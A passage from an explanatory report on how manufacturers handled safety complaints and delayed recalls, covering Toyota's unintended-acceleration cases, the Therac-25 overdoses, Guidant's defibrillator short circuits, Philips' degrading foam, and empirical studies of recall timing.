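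The complaints also described a mix of problems. Many reported a shudder during gear changes or an engine that surged under light throttle, and Toyota issued repair bulletins for these problems. In 2004 an owner who petitioned NHTSA cited 37 other complaints, and the agency set 34 of them aside as minor.

Between 2003 and 2009, NHTSA opened eight investigations of unintended acceleration in Toyotas, most of them at the request of owners. Six ended without a recall, and according to the panel, the agency never determined a cause in most of the eight. The agency usually reasoned from the Audi findings: the surge began at parking speed, the driver said the brakes failed at once, and inspectors found nothing wrong with the brakes.

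### Floor mats

NHTSA knew what wrong-pedal reports looked like, so it noticed when it received a different kind. In March 2007 it opened an investigation of the Lexus ES 350, a luxury sedan related to the Camry, based on five complaints. These drivers had pressed the accelerator on purpose, and the car kept accelerating after they lifted their foot, in some cases for miles. Investigators found that a rubber all-weather mat, which Toyota sold as an accessory, could slide forward and trap the pedal.

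The agency then wrote to 1,986 owners. Its test report, which the Center for Auto Safety's *FOIA Request* (2009) reproduces, records 600 replies, 59 of which described unintended acceleration. That is 10 percent of those who replied and 3 percent of those asked. Owners who had experienced unintended acceleration were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may lie between the two. Even 3 percent of the 98,454 cars would be about 2,900 owners, whereas NHTSA and Toyota together had 40 complaints on file that August.

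The tests also showed why drivers could not stop. With the throttle stuck open, pumping the brakes used up the vacuum that assists them, and stopping took more than 150 pounds of force on the pedal instead of 30. The car had a start button instead of a key, and the driver had to hold it down for three seconds to turn off the engine while the car was moving. Few owners knew this, and the manual did not mention the three seconds.

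In September 2007 Toyota recalled 55,000 floor mats while maintaining that neither the mats nor the cars had a safety defect. In August 2009 a dealer near San Diego lent Mark Saylor, a highway patrol officer, a Lexus ES 350 with an unsecured mat meant for a larger Lexus. The car sped out of control and crashed, killing Saylor and three members of his family. Three days earlier another customer had driven the same car and complained that the mat had trapped the pedal. That complaint identified the car and the cause, so acting on it did not require statistics.

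That autumn Toyota announced a recall of 3.8 million vehicles to reshape the pedals. In January 2010 it recalled 2.3 million for a separate fault, "sticky" pedals that returned slowly because of friction in one part.

### What publicity does to the count

The panel worked out how many speed control complaints each Camry model drew per 100,000 insured vehicle years.

| Year of complaint | 2001 model (cable throttle) | 2002 model | 2003 model | 2004 model | 2005 model |
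|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4 | | | | |
| 2002 | 2 | 18 | | | |
| 2003 | under 1 | 9 | 25 | | |
| 2004 | 2 | 22 | 22 | 33 | |
| 2005 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 22 |
| 2006 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

In March 2004 NHTSA opened a widely reported investigation of the 2002 and 2003 models. The complaint rate for the 2002 model more than doubled that year and then fell by almost three quarters, although the agency had closed the case without a recall.

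The surge after the Saylor crash was far larger. According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), 71 percent of the acceleration complaints about Toyotas since 2000 arrived after the company announced its pedal recall in October 2009. In the almost ten years before that recall, the agency had received 11 complaints about fatal crashes involving 15 deaths. In the next five months it received 39 more, involving 45 deaths, and half of those crashes had happened more than two years earlier. Complaints about other makes rose too.

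A late report can still be true. Publicity tells people they can complain, so a surge in complaints may reveal problems that had gone unreported. But NHTSA followed up many of the fatal cases and confirmed a vehicle fault in only two crashes, Saylor's and one other, both involving floor mats.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, argues that news coverage does not explain the complaints, because Camrys with electronic throttles drew more complaints than those without, even before any coverage began. The table partly supports this. The 2002 model's first-year complaint rate was more than four times the 2001 model's, and the 2001 model's rate barely moved during the publicity of 2004. But the redesign also changed the accelerator pedal. NHTSA's testers later noticed that the new pedal resisted the foot somewhat as the brake pedal did, and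 speculated that drivers might find the two harder to tell apart. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2011) audited the agency's investigations but did not analyze how much news reports drove the complaints.

### Was it the electronics?

By 2010 NHTSA could check drivers' accounts against event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed and pedal data when a car crashes. It examined 58 Toyota crashes in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. Of the 40 that had usable data and fitted that description, one involved a trapped pedal, and the agency attributed the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of those 39 the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second. Critics suspected the sensors that supply the accelerator reading, but the brake reading comes from a separate switch.

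NHTSA also asked NASA to examine the throttle system. NASA's engineers analyzed more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. They found two ways in which the throttle could in theory open wide undetected. The first required two simultaneous faults in the pedal sensors, within a narrow range of electrical resistance. If such double faults were happening on the road, single faults should have been far more common, and dealers would have been replacing many pedals, but warranty records showed fewer such repairs than there were complaints. The second was a software failure that the backup processor missed. NASA found no sign of one but cautioned that no practical amount of testing can show software to be free of faults. The car website Edmunds offered $1 million to anyone who could demonstrate a new cause, and Just Auto reports that nobody won.

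In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury considered whether a software fault had caused a 2007 crash. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped up as she left a highway. She pulled the parking brake, and the car left long skid marks before it crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that corruption of a single bit of memory could stop the software task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open, and that the fail-safes would not reliably catch this. He also testified that the main processor's memory lacked the error correction that NASA had understood it to have. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown such a fault occurring on the road. The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota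 settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

The verdict and NASA's findings are compatible. NASA was looking for a fault that could explain many complaints, and the crash recorders make such a fault very unlikely in the parking-lot cases. Barr needed a fault that could explain one crash on a highway exit. A corrupted bit disappears when the car is switched off, so neither side could prove what had happened in Bookout's car.

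### A right process and wrong results

In a Toyota factory, any worker who spots a problem can pull a rope, the andon cord, to stop the line until someone fixes it. But the Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel found that Toyota met complaints from customers and regulators with skepticism and defensiveness. In one of its examples, Toyota found in a 2003 test that a trim panel with a missing clip could trap the accelerator of the Sienna minivan. The company began inspecting every van on the line and redesigned the trim panel by June, but it did nothing for the 26,501 vans it had already built until January 2009, after NHTSA had opened an investigation.

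The panel traced the defensiveness to Toyota's own principle that "the right process will produce the right results". Managers who believe their process is right will look for the cause of a bad result outside it, most obviously in the customer. The principle is even less reliable for safety, because a factory can correctly build a car whose design lets a mat trap the pedal. Toyota treated safety as part of quality. When the panel asked which executive was in charge of safety, Toyota named someone whose official biography didn't mention safety.

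The panel also blamed central control. Toyota's head office in Japan decided on American recalls, and information mostly flowed to Japan but not back out to other regions. A British recall in 2000 over a Lexus mat that could interfere with the accelerator did not alert the American staff. In 2006 Toyota corrected a software error that made Camry engines knock in Japan. American drivers described the same error as "hesitation", and Toyota took almost two years to recognize it and apply the correction.

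As an alternative, the panel described Four Seasons hotels, which assume that errors will happen however good the process is. Staff enter anything that inconveniences a guest in a "Glitch Report", and managers review it every morning. Visiting executives praise hotels with enough entries and criticize those with too few, since a short list may mean that staff are not reporting problems.

The panel recommended that Toyota:

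- set up an independent team, reporting to the company's president, to gather complaints, warranty data and owners' online comments and look for early warnings
- appoint a safety officer in each market to monitor complaints and defect investigations
- consider a single chief executive for North America
- stop counting delayed rules and smaller recalls as "wins" over the regulator

In an internal presentation, Toyota's Washington office took credit for saving over $100 million by negotiating the limited floor mat recall of 2007.

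Toyota paid the panel's members on terms that its chairman would not disclose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota's culture creates blind spots, safety panel reports*. The panel did not investigate individual incidents, and it offered its account of the defensiveness as a possibility.

The Justice Department's settlement of March 2014 describes worse conduct. Toyota paid $1.2 billion, accepted an independent monitor and admitted that it had misled the public, and in return prosecutors deferred a wire fraud charge. After the Saylor crash, Toyota had told customers that its recall addressed the "root cause" of unintended acceleration. Its engineers knew that the Corolla, which it had not recalled, was among the worst models for trapped pedals. Toyota also knew about the sticky pedals. In October 2009 it canceled a planned change to the American version of that part and told staff not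 to put the cancellation in writing, so that NHTSA would not find out. Misplaced faith in a process may explain why Toyota was slow to look for a cause, but not why it hid one, which is closer to what GM did after 2012.

### What a firm can do before it knows the cause

These cases suggest that a company should treat a user's report as good evidence that something happened but much weaker evidence of why. Drivers who said they had braked had usually pressed the accelerator by mistake, but they had still crashed, and the car's design may have made that mistake more likely.

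A company can protect people against several possible causes at once. Audi did this with the shift lock, and Toyota did it with a brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. The override works for a trapped pedal and should work for many electronic faults, though it cannot help someone whose foot is only on the accelerator. Toyota put it in all its 2011 models. Safeguards also need testing because they can create new hazards. Toyota required drivers to hold the start button for three seconds to switch off a moving car, so that nobody would do it by accident, but this could also delay a driver trying to stop a runaway engine.

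Interim warnings cost even less. In September 2009, Toyota told owners of seven models to remove the driver's floor mat, weeks before it had a repair. It could have given all of them that advice in 2007, when it sent a narrower warning to owners of two of those models.

While the cause is disputed, the company has to collect evidence that can distinguish between the possible causes. NHTSA's five Lexus complaints were informative because investigators looked at the speed and the driver's first action, and did not rely on the part the owner had blamed. Toyota's event data recorders were a better source, but until shortly before the panel reported, the company had only one device in the United States that could read them. Ford and GM had sold such readers to anyone for years. After the recalls, Toyota formed teams to contact customers within 24 hours of a report of unintended acceleration and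 inspect the car where necessary.

Until that evidence is in, a company should limit its public statements to what it has established. According to Just Auto, a Toyota executive told the press in late 2009 that NHTSA had investigated repeatedly and found no defect beyond unsecured or incompatible mats. That left out the trim in the Sienna, which Toyota had recalled in January 2009 after an NHTSA investigation. In November Toyota also announced that cars with the right mat, properly secured, had no defect. Two days later, according to the panel, NHTSA publicly called that claim "inaccurate and misleading" because the design of the pedal and floor helped trap the pedal. An investigation that finds no cause also doesn't show that the cars are safe, and by then Toyota knew about the sticky pedals.

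## Medical devices: Therac-25, Guidant and Philips

Most of the Toyota drivers who said they had braked were wrong, as their crash recorders showed, but the patients in the Therac-25 accidents were right when their accounts conflicted with the machine's readings.

### Therac-25: a fault the maker could not reproduce

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. No official body investigated the accidents as a whole, so Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could learn little about how AECL managed its software,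 so their account is stronger on what the company told hospitals than on why.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumors with a beam of electrons and deep ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam fired while the turntable was set for electrons, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which a single programmer had written over several years. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying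 the number.

The first patient known to have received an overdose from a Therac-25 was a woman in Marietta, Georgia, who felt a "red-hot sensation" in June 1985 and told the technician that he had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not. In July a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, gave another patient an overdose. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It modified the switch and told users that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In December a Therac-25 burned a patient in Yakima, Washington. AECL wrote to the clinic in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, though it had known about the Hamilton accident for seven months.

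On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings, and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a reading that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation she requested. She pressed the key to proceed because, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the machine stopped all the time and the only consequence until then had been inconvenience. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 malfunction messages on some days. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second beam hit him. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator did not know anything was wrong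 until he pounded on the door. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. He died five months after the accident.

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the Malfunction 54 message. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, says he asked whether there had been any other reports of overexposure, and that AECL's staff, including the quality assurance manager, said they knew of none. The engineers suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock. An independent firm checked the wiring and found nothing wrong, and Hager put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction and saw the same message, and the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

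Hager and the operator then stayed at the console until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The essential condition was speed, and AECL's engineers could reproduce the fault once Hager told them to type fast. Leveson and Turner traced it to the following sequence:

1. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the entry as complete and began to set up the beam for the mode shown, which was X-ray.
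2. Setting the magnets that steered the beam took about eight seconds.
3. The program should have checked for corrections throughout that time. Because of a coding error, it checked only while it set the first magnet.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, so this part of the program missed the change.
5. Another part of the program, which controlled the turntable, read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position.
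6. The beam fired at X-ray strength with no target or filter in the way.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of several processes finishes first. The dose reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. A slow typist would never trigger the fault. The operator in Tyler typed quickly because she was experienced, while engineers testing a machine carefully tend to type slowly.

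Even a tester who types at the right speed can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in a proportion q of attempts, the chance that n attempts all miss it is (1 − q)^n. Suppose it appears once in 500 treatments. That is more often than it appeared in Tyler, where the machine had treated over 500 patients, most of them many times. A hundred test runs would miss it 82 percent of the time, and a tester would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. AECL's day of testing was therefore weak evidence that the machine was safe, but the company gave it more weight than a patient's burns.

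The Therac-20 had the same software error. After the news from Tyler, a physicist in Chicago worked out why his center's Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started to use it. The students made unusual edits, the software set the machine up wrongly, and the protective circuits cut the power. Each blown fuse was a near miss that staff had treated as a maintenance problem.

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up. The FDA objected that the letter didn't mention the danger, and in May 1986 it declared the machine defective. Fixing the known fault did not prevent a second patient in Yakima from receiving a fatal overdose in January 1987, because an unrelated software error caused it. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator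 pressed a button at that instant, the program skipped the check. AECL finally added hardware locks, which protect patients even from undiscovered software errors, much as Audi's shift lock worked whatever caused the surge.

### Guidant: new units fixed, old units sold

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, monitors the heart, and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerously fast. Guidant, an American device maker, sold one called the Ventak Prizm 2 DR. In 2002 the company learned that electricity could arc between two parts of the device and short-circuit it when it tried to deliver a shock. Guidant changed its manufacturing process that April and again in November, and there are no reports of arcing in units made after the second change.

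Guidant did not tell doctors about the flaw or take back the units it had already made. According to *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006), doctors implanted about 4,000 more of the old units after the fix. Guidant shipped 1,300 of these from its own stock, and the rest were already with hospitals or sales staff. Toyota did much the same in 2003, when it corrected new Sienna vans but not old ones.

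The company's defense was the low failure rate. A statement reprinted in the blog post *Guidant's Short Circuit, Reloaded* (2005) calls the original model "a highly reliable life-saving device" on the strength of the data. The data did support that. Guidant compared each model with a reliability standard, using the formula

R = e^(−λT),

where R is the proportion of devices still working after T months and λ is the proportion that fail each month. In 2005 the standard allowed 0.065 percent a month over five years, and the goal that would make Guidant the industry leader was 0.032 percent. The Prizm 2 DR did better than the goal.

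But the standard allowed about 3.8 percent of devices to fail within 60 months from all causes combined, except normal battery depletion. Doctors had implanted an estimated 24,000 of the affected devices, so more than 900 could have failed in five years without breaching it. By May 2005 Guidant knew of 26 short circuits, about one in 900 devices. A fault that disables the device exactly when the patient needs it could easily go unnoticed within an allowance that size. The panel, 12 outside doctors, engineers and other experts whom Guidant had commissioned, found that the company had no chart that tracked individual life-threatening faults over time.

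Guidant also argued that warning people could hurt them. Many patients who learned of the flaw would have the device replaced, and Guidant judged the surgery to be riskier than a possible short circuit. Later events partly support this. A survey of 37 implanting doctors found that between 24 and 39 percent of the devices in five recalls had been removed, and the panel thought that better-informed doctors would have replaced fewer. Silence might therefore have spared some patients an unnecessary operation. But the argument doesn't apply to the 4,000 units still in boxes, because implanting a new unit instead of an old one involves no extra surgery. Even for implanted devices, the balance of risks depends on the patient. Someone whose heart has already stopped once has far more to lose from a failed shock than someone whose device is a precaution, and a doctor can only take that into account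 if they know about the flaw.

Guidant's triage grid rated any life-threatening malfunction red, however rare, making it stricter than the grid NHTSA uses for cars. But a red rating only sent the case to a committee. The company told doctors about a problem only if the device performed worse than expected or if Guidant had advice that would improve patients' care. The panel understood the second condition to mean that engineers had already found a cause and a remedy.

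The case did not reach anyone who might have overruled the engineers. One engineer opened it in May 2002 after two failures, and the company closed it in April 2003. The engineer who monitored it afterward did not reopen it as failures continued, believing that Guidant had already fixed the problem, though thousands of people still had unfixed units. Guidant reopened it in November 2004, after 21 failures. By then one engineer had taken over from another without a proper handover, and at times Guidant had filled only one of its three posts for engineers reviewing defibrillators. Many employees received a regular summary of open cases called the Red Book, and the panel suspected that this reassured everyone, since nobody on the long distribution list raised an alarm. The engineers turned to three people for medical advice, one of whom was a veterinarian. The division's chief medical officer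 learned of the short circuits in March 2004 from a sales representative, in casual conversation at a conference.

Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with an inherited heart condition, died on March 14, 2005, while mountain biking in Utah, after his Guidant defibrillator, a Prizm 2 DR, short-circuited. Ten days before his death, Guidant had heard about another patient's cardiac arrest, according to The New York Times' *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (2005). Oukrop's doctors, Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, met company officials in mid-May and did not believe anyone had mentioned that case. The officials did tell them that Guidant had fixed the flaw three years before. HealthDay (2005) reports that the doctors then found earlier short circuits in the FDA's public database, and that 47 of their other patients had the same device.

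Guidant's committee for serious cases met about the problem on May 23, when the newspaper was about to publish. The company wrote to doctors two days later, and the FDA put the June recall in its most serious category. The New York Times' *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (2005) explained that patients with recalled implants had to decide with their doctors whether to operate.

A related model, the Contak Renewal, had the same kind of flaw and failed more often. This time Guidant's managers learned of the failures early, and they stopped shipping the device on August 26, 2004. But they left 368 units with hospitals and sales staff for doctors to implant, and planned to tell the sales force that a manufacturing problem had caused the shortage. In January 2005 a committee discussed whether to withdraw the remaining units or wait. According to its record, doctors would have implanted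 most of them by the time the statistics were certain, "making the issue of pre-implant recall moot". A company that requires statistical certainty before a recall will get this result whenever its stock sells faster than failures accumulate.

The panel's main recommendation was that a preventable death should never be outweighed by statistics showing that the product performs within expectations. It rejected using a fixed number of failures as the trigger for warning doctors, because the right number depends on the defect, how fast cases are accumulating, and what happens to the patient. It recommended that a single failure be enough for review if it could kill, has a suspected cause, and is likely to recur. All other failures should be judged case by case, with doctors taking part and the decision kept independent of commercial considerations. The panel proposed an outside committee modeled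 on the boards that monitor clinical trials and can advise stopping them. It also advised engineers to stop calling failures "random", a word Guidant had used too readily even after it knew the cause.

The panel accepted that Guidant had reported the defects to the FDA as the rules required, but a criminal case later showed that it had not fully done so. Guidant had reported individual failures, but in 2003 it told the FDA that the November 2002 change to the Prizm did not affect the device's performance. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) records Guidant's admission that this was false. Guidant also admitted to not reporting a notice about the Renewal that it sent to doctors in March 2005. The notice followed the death of a patient in Spain in July 2004. About a week before the death, the patient's device had displayed a warning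 about a shorted lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart. The doctor had tested the leads, found nothing wrong and sent the patient home. The notice gave doctors new instructions for the warning, but did not mention the short circuits, the death, or that the fault might be in the device itself.

The two accounts disagree about that death. The panel had understood that the specific cause was a manufacturing error unique to one unit, and Guidant had left the death out of its projections with the FDA's agreement. In court, Guidant admitted that it was the first reported death from the Renewal's flaw. Whether a death counts as part of a series can depend on how narrowly an engineer defines its cause.

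The judge rejected the first plea agreement, partly because it included no probation. In January 2011 he accepted the plea and sentenced the company to more than $296 million in fines and forfeiture and three years of probation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety* (2011) reports that Guidant had advised its sales staff to tell doctors that "nothing was broken" with the Renewal. Both crimes concerned what Guidant told the regulator, and the court found that neither had directly harmed a patient. Neither charge covered the sale of old stock, which the government pursued in a separate civil suit that was settled for $30 million in 2013.

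A company's incentive to stay silent depends on sales as much as on the fine. In the last two quarters of 2005, Guidant's American sales of pacemakers and defibrillators were $246 million lower than a year before. Some of that loss came from the flaw and some from the concealment, and an executive deciding in 2002 whether to speak up could not have separated the two.

### Philips: eleven years of black dust

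Philips bought Respironics, an American maker of breathing machines, in 2007. Most of its customers used the machines every night for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The company lined the machines with polyurethane foam, the kind used in sofas, to reduce noise. Studies had already shown that this foam breaks down in heat and moisture. The company's main competitor chose a different foam.

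In June 2010 Philips found foam particles in a machine that a customer had returned. By the end of 2014 it had more than 500 reports of contamination, and by 2015 at least 25 complaints identified the foam as the cause. Device makers must report potentially harmful malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, which interviewed more than 200 people and obtained internal records, found that Philips withheld more than 3,700 complaints from the agency over 11 years and handed them over after the recall.

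Other parts of the company had better evidence than the complaint files. In 2015 a Philips subsidiary in Japan received complaints of crumbling foam in ventilators. Philips repaired the machines there and kept using the foam everywhere else. That year an engineer asked the supplier whether it had ever seen this happen. Tests in 2016 showed the foam was degrading. In 2018, after more complaints from Australia, engineer Vincent Testa wrote to the supplier that the foam was shedding into the air path and that this was "not a good situation for our users". Philips called more than a dozen engineers and safety supervisors to urgent meetings, then replaced the foam in some ventilators but not in its bestselling DreamStation. It opened a formal investigation in 2019.

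Two internal evaluations begun in late 2020 concluded that the foam and its chemicals could cause life-threatening injury, and both rated the risk "UNACCEPTABLE". In April 2021 Philips launched a new model with a different foam, alerted the FDA and, late in the month, told investors about the problem. It did not tell customers until mid-June, when it recalled millions of machines. People kept using the devices during those seven weeks, although Philips had already set aside 250 million euros to deal with the problem.

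Former employees told the reporters that managers had repeatedly dismissed the problem. "There were people who knew and knew for a long time", said a former compliance supervisor. The former employees spoke anonymously and with hindsight, and two who believed that the head office in Amsterdam knew cited no document. The emails, the repairs in Japan and the tests do not depend on anyone's memory. Philips's operating profit from ventilators, sleep apnea machines and other devices more than doubled in 2020 to about $800 million, as the pandemic raised demand for ventilators. That gave managers a motive to wait, though no published document shows that any of them delayed for that reason.

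Philips replied that it had received limited complaints about the foam before the recall, that it had evaluated them case by case and judged that they did not have to be reported, and that it learned of the problem's "potential significance" in early 2021. But FDA inspectors who visited its plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, between August and November 2021 listed at least 14 tests or assessments from April 2016 onward that had made the company aware of concerns about the foam. They criticized Philips for not opening a formal corrective process until 2019. They also reported that a keyword search had found more than 222,000 complaints from 2008 to 2017 containing words such as "particles", "foam", "airway" and "black".

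These observations are the inspectors' own, not a final ruling by the agency. The 222,000 figure counts complaints that matched a loose filter, not foam failures. Almost any complaint about a breathing machine might mention an airway, and one about a black power cord would match too. But the company could still have read a random sample of a few hundred, estimated how many of the total described crumbling foam, and repeated this each year to see whether the number was rising.

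Whether the foam made people ill is still disputed. After the recall, Philips reported that chemicals from the DreamStation and similar machines were unlikely to cause "appreciable harm". The foam had repeatedly tested positive for genotoxicity, the ability to damage a cell's genetic material, but Philips said an outside assessment still found harm unlikely. Three experts who reviewed four of the tests for the reporters disagreed. In October 2023 the FDA said the testing Philips had shared was not adequate to evaluate the risks fully, which is different from finding that the machines caused disease, and Philips agreed to do more. Studies in France and Canada found no higher risk of cancer among Philips users, though the French researchers wanted a longer follow-up and the Canadian data lacked information on how regularly people used their machines.

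Reports of deaths cannot establish whether the foam killed anyone. Between April 2021 and the end of 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports about the foam, 561 of which mentioned a death. Nearly all the reports arrived after Philips's announcement, and we can learn little from such a large jump beyond the effect of publicity. Many users were older and some were already gravely ill, so thousands would have died in that time whatever machine they used. At least ten of the complaints that Philips had held back also listed a death, with little information about the patient or the cause. Such a report is a reason to examine the machine and ask about the patient, and it loses much of its value if nobody does so for years.

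In 2023 Philips agreed to pay at least $479 million to reimburse buyers. In April 2024 it agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle claims for injuries and medical monitoring, without admitting that its machines had caused any injuries. That month a federal court also approved a consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) that barred Philips from selling new sleep apnea machines in the United States until it met the FDA's conditions.

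### What case-by-case review misses

Black dust in a breathing machine has many innocent explanations, including a dirty bedroom, an old filter, or mold. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of an innocent explanation at 90 percent for each complaint. Dismissing any single complaint is then reasonable. But if the explanations are independent, the chance that 25 complaints are all innocent is 0.9^25, or about 7 percent, and for 100 complaints it is less than 1 in 30,000. A reviewer who dismisses them all can defend each decision and still almost certainly miss a problem with the product, and an audit that rechecked the decisions one by one would not find the mistake.

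The calculation fails if the complaints share an innocent explanation. Hundreds of Audi drivers reported that their brakes had failed, but the number of reports did not strengthen the evidence for a brake fault, because pressing the wrong pedal could explain all of them. Philips offered a shared explanation when it blamed ozone cleaners, which some customers used to disinfect their machines. A company therefore needs to test such an explanation, for example by checking whether the foam also crumbled in machines never cleaned with ozone.

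Reviewing complaints one at a time also hides whether a fault is in one unit or in the design. All of the Philips machines, as many as 15 million, contained the same foam, and heat and humidity would act on all of them. The low complaint rate, about 3,700 complaints or roughly one for every 4,000 machines, mostly reflected how many users had noticed the problem and complained. Once tests in 2016 had shown why the foam broke down, the number of complaints was no longer the best measure of the danger. The same applies to Guidant's short circuits after April 2002, when the company knew which units had the flaw.

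The phrase "case by case" can mean two different things. Philips judged each complaint separately, while Guidant's panel recommended judging each defect separately, using all the reports about it, instead of waiting for a fixed number of failures. The Philips history is not evidence against the panel's approach, but that approach only works if someone has already gathered the reports.

| Case | What one report showed | Who held the rest |
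|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | A burned patient and a machine that passed its tests | AECL had the other hospitals' reports; the operator knew how she had typed |
| Guidant | One short circuit in a reliable model | Engineers had the full list of failures; doctors knew which patients were most at risk |
| Philips | Dirt in one machine | The complaint files, the Japanese subsidiary, the test engineers and the foam supplier each had part of it |

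In all three cases, only the manufacturer was in a position to combine the evidence. The FDA had some of Guidant's failure reports, but it was receiving about 180,000 device reports a year, and Oukrop's doctors found the relevant ones only because they knew what to look for. AECL did particular damage by assuring the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that there had been no other accidents. Hager solved the problem after the second accident in Tyler, when he finally had two reports of the same fault from the same operator, three weeks apart.

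## What recall statistics and economic models show about delay

The histories of GM, Guidant and Philips cannot show how common delay is or what usually lengthens it. Researchers have tried to find out by studying hundreds or thousands of recalls and reports, though for each case they often know only a few dates, the failed part and the number of complaints. Economists have calculated when a firm that cares only about profit would choose to wait.

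### Complaints as a forecast

Complaints help predict recalls, so a carmaker can't dismiss them as pure noise. Finance researchers counted the complaints that NHTSA received about each make, model and model year in each quarter, and found that recalls were more likely in the quarter after a higher count. They estimated that a recall with no complaints in the year before it covered about 8,800 cars, while one with its maker's highest pre-recall complaint count covered about 1.27 million. Part of that gap arises because the counts aren't adjusted for the number of cars on the road, and a model with more cars draws more complaints even if its defect is no worse.

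Share prices fell only when the maker announced the recall, not as complaints came in. The carmakers' top five executives did better than the market. They sold significant amounts of their own shares before recalls, particularly when there were many complaints. The researchers compared the three months before each recall with the three months on either side. An executive who sold may have known a recall was coming, or may only have seen a rising count of complaints that anyone could have looked up. The pattern does not show that executives postponed recalls in order to sell, but it makes it less likely that news of trouble generally fails to reach the top.

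The timing of a recall depends on what the complaints describe as well as how many there are. In a doctoral thesis, *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, Jia (2024) used text analysis on the complaints behind 991 American car recalls between 1993 and 2019. Recalls came sooner when the complaints closely matched the defect that the maker eventually named, especially for older models and for recalls that covered several brands. Ambiguous complaints slowed recalls, especially when they described a severe defect or came from diverse sources.

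Jia's measure of relevance compares complaints with the defect named in the recall, so nobody could have calculated it while the case was open. The result supports collecting better detail at intake, but it doesn't give a triage team a score for open cases.

### New chief executives and crowded weeks

Recall rates also vary with how long a chief executive has been in the job. Kevin Mayo, George Ball and Alex Mills studied 125 listed American makers of consumer products, which had 307 new chief executives and 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. Indiana University's summary, *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), reports that the recall rate was 77 percent higher in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. The researchers suggest that a new chief executive can blame the previous one, though they cannot tell whether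 the behavior is conscious. The effect was larger when the predecessor had left with a damaged reputation. Another possible explanation is that boards often replace a chief executive because the company is in trouble, and the newcomer may order a review that finds old defects.

Other companies' recalls also affect when a company announces its own. *Hiding in the Herd*, by Ujjal Mukherjee and four co-authors, models two carmakers that each have a defect to announce. In the model, investors punish the first recall more than the second, so each firm waits until keeping the product on the market costs more than going first. Once one has announced, the other does best to follow at once, because its penalty grows the longer it waits. The paper then analyzes 3,117 American car recalls over 48 years with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another,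 and finds that 73 percent of the recalls fell in clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. The first recall in a cluster brought a stock market penalty up to 67 percent larger than the later ones.

In only about 30 percent of the 266 clusters did any later recall involve the same kind of component as the first, so faulty parts that several carmakers bought from the same supplier, the obvious innocent explanation, do not explain most of the clusters. The clustering is moderate, however, because three quarters of the recalls fell within clusters that, at 34 days each, filled about half of the days in the study. In the week around the announcement, the first recall in a cluster cost its maker an average of 0.89 percent of its share price, or about $270 million for a company of average size in the sample, but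 within 25 days the loss was no longer distinguishable from zero. A manager who wanted to avoid that loss might hold a finished decision for a few weeks, but the loss cannot account for a delay of years like GM's.

*Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021), a University of Notre Dame summary, describes the researchers' proposal to make carmakers tell NHTSA when they first became aware of each defect, as the FDA requires of drug and device makers.

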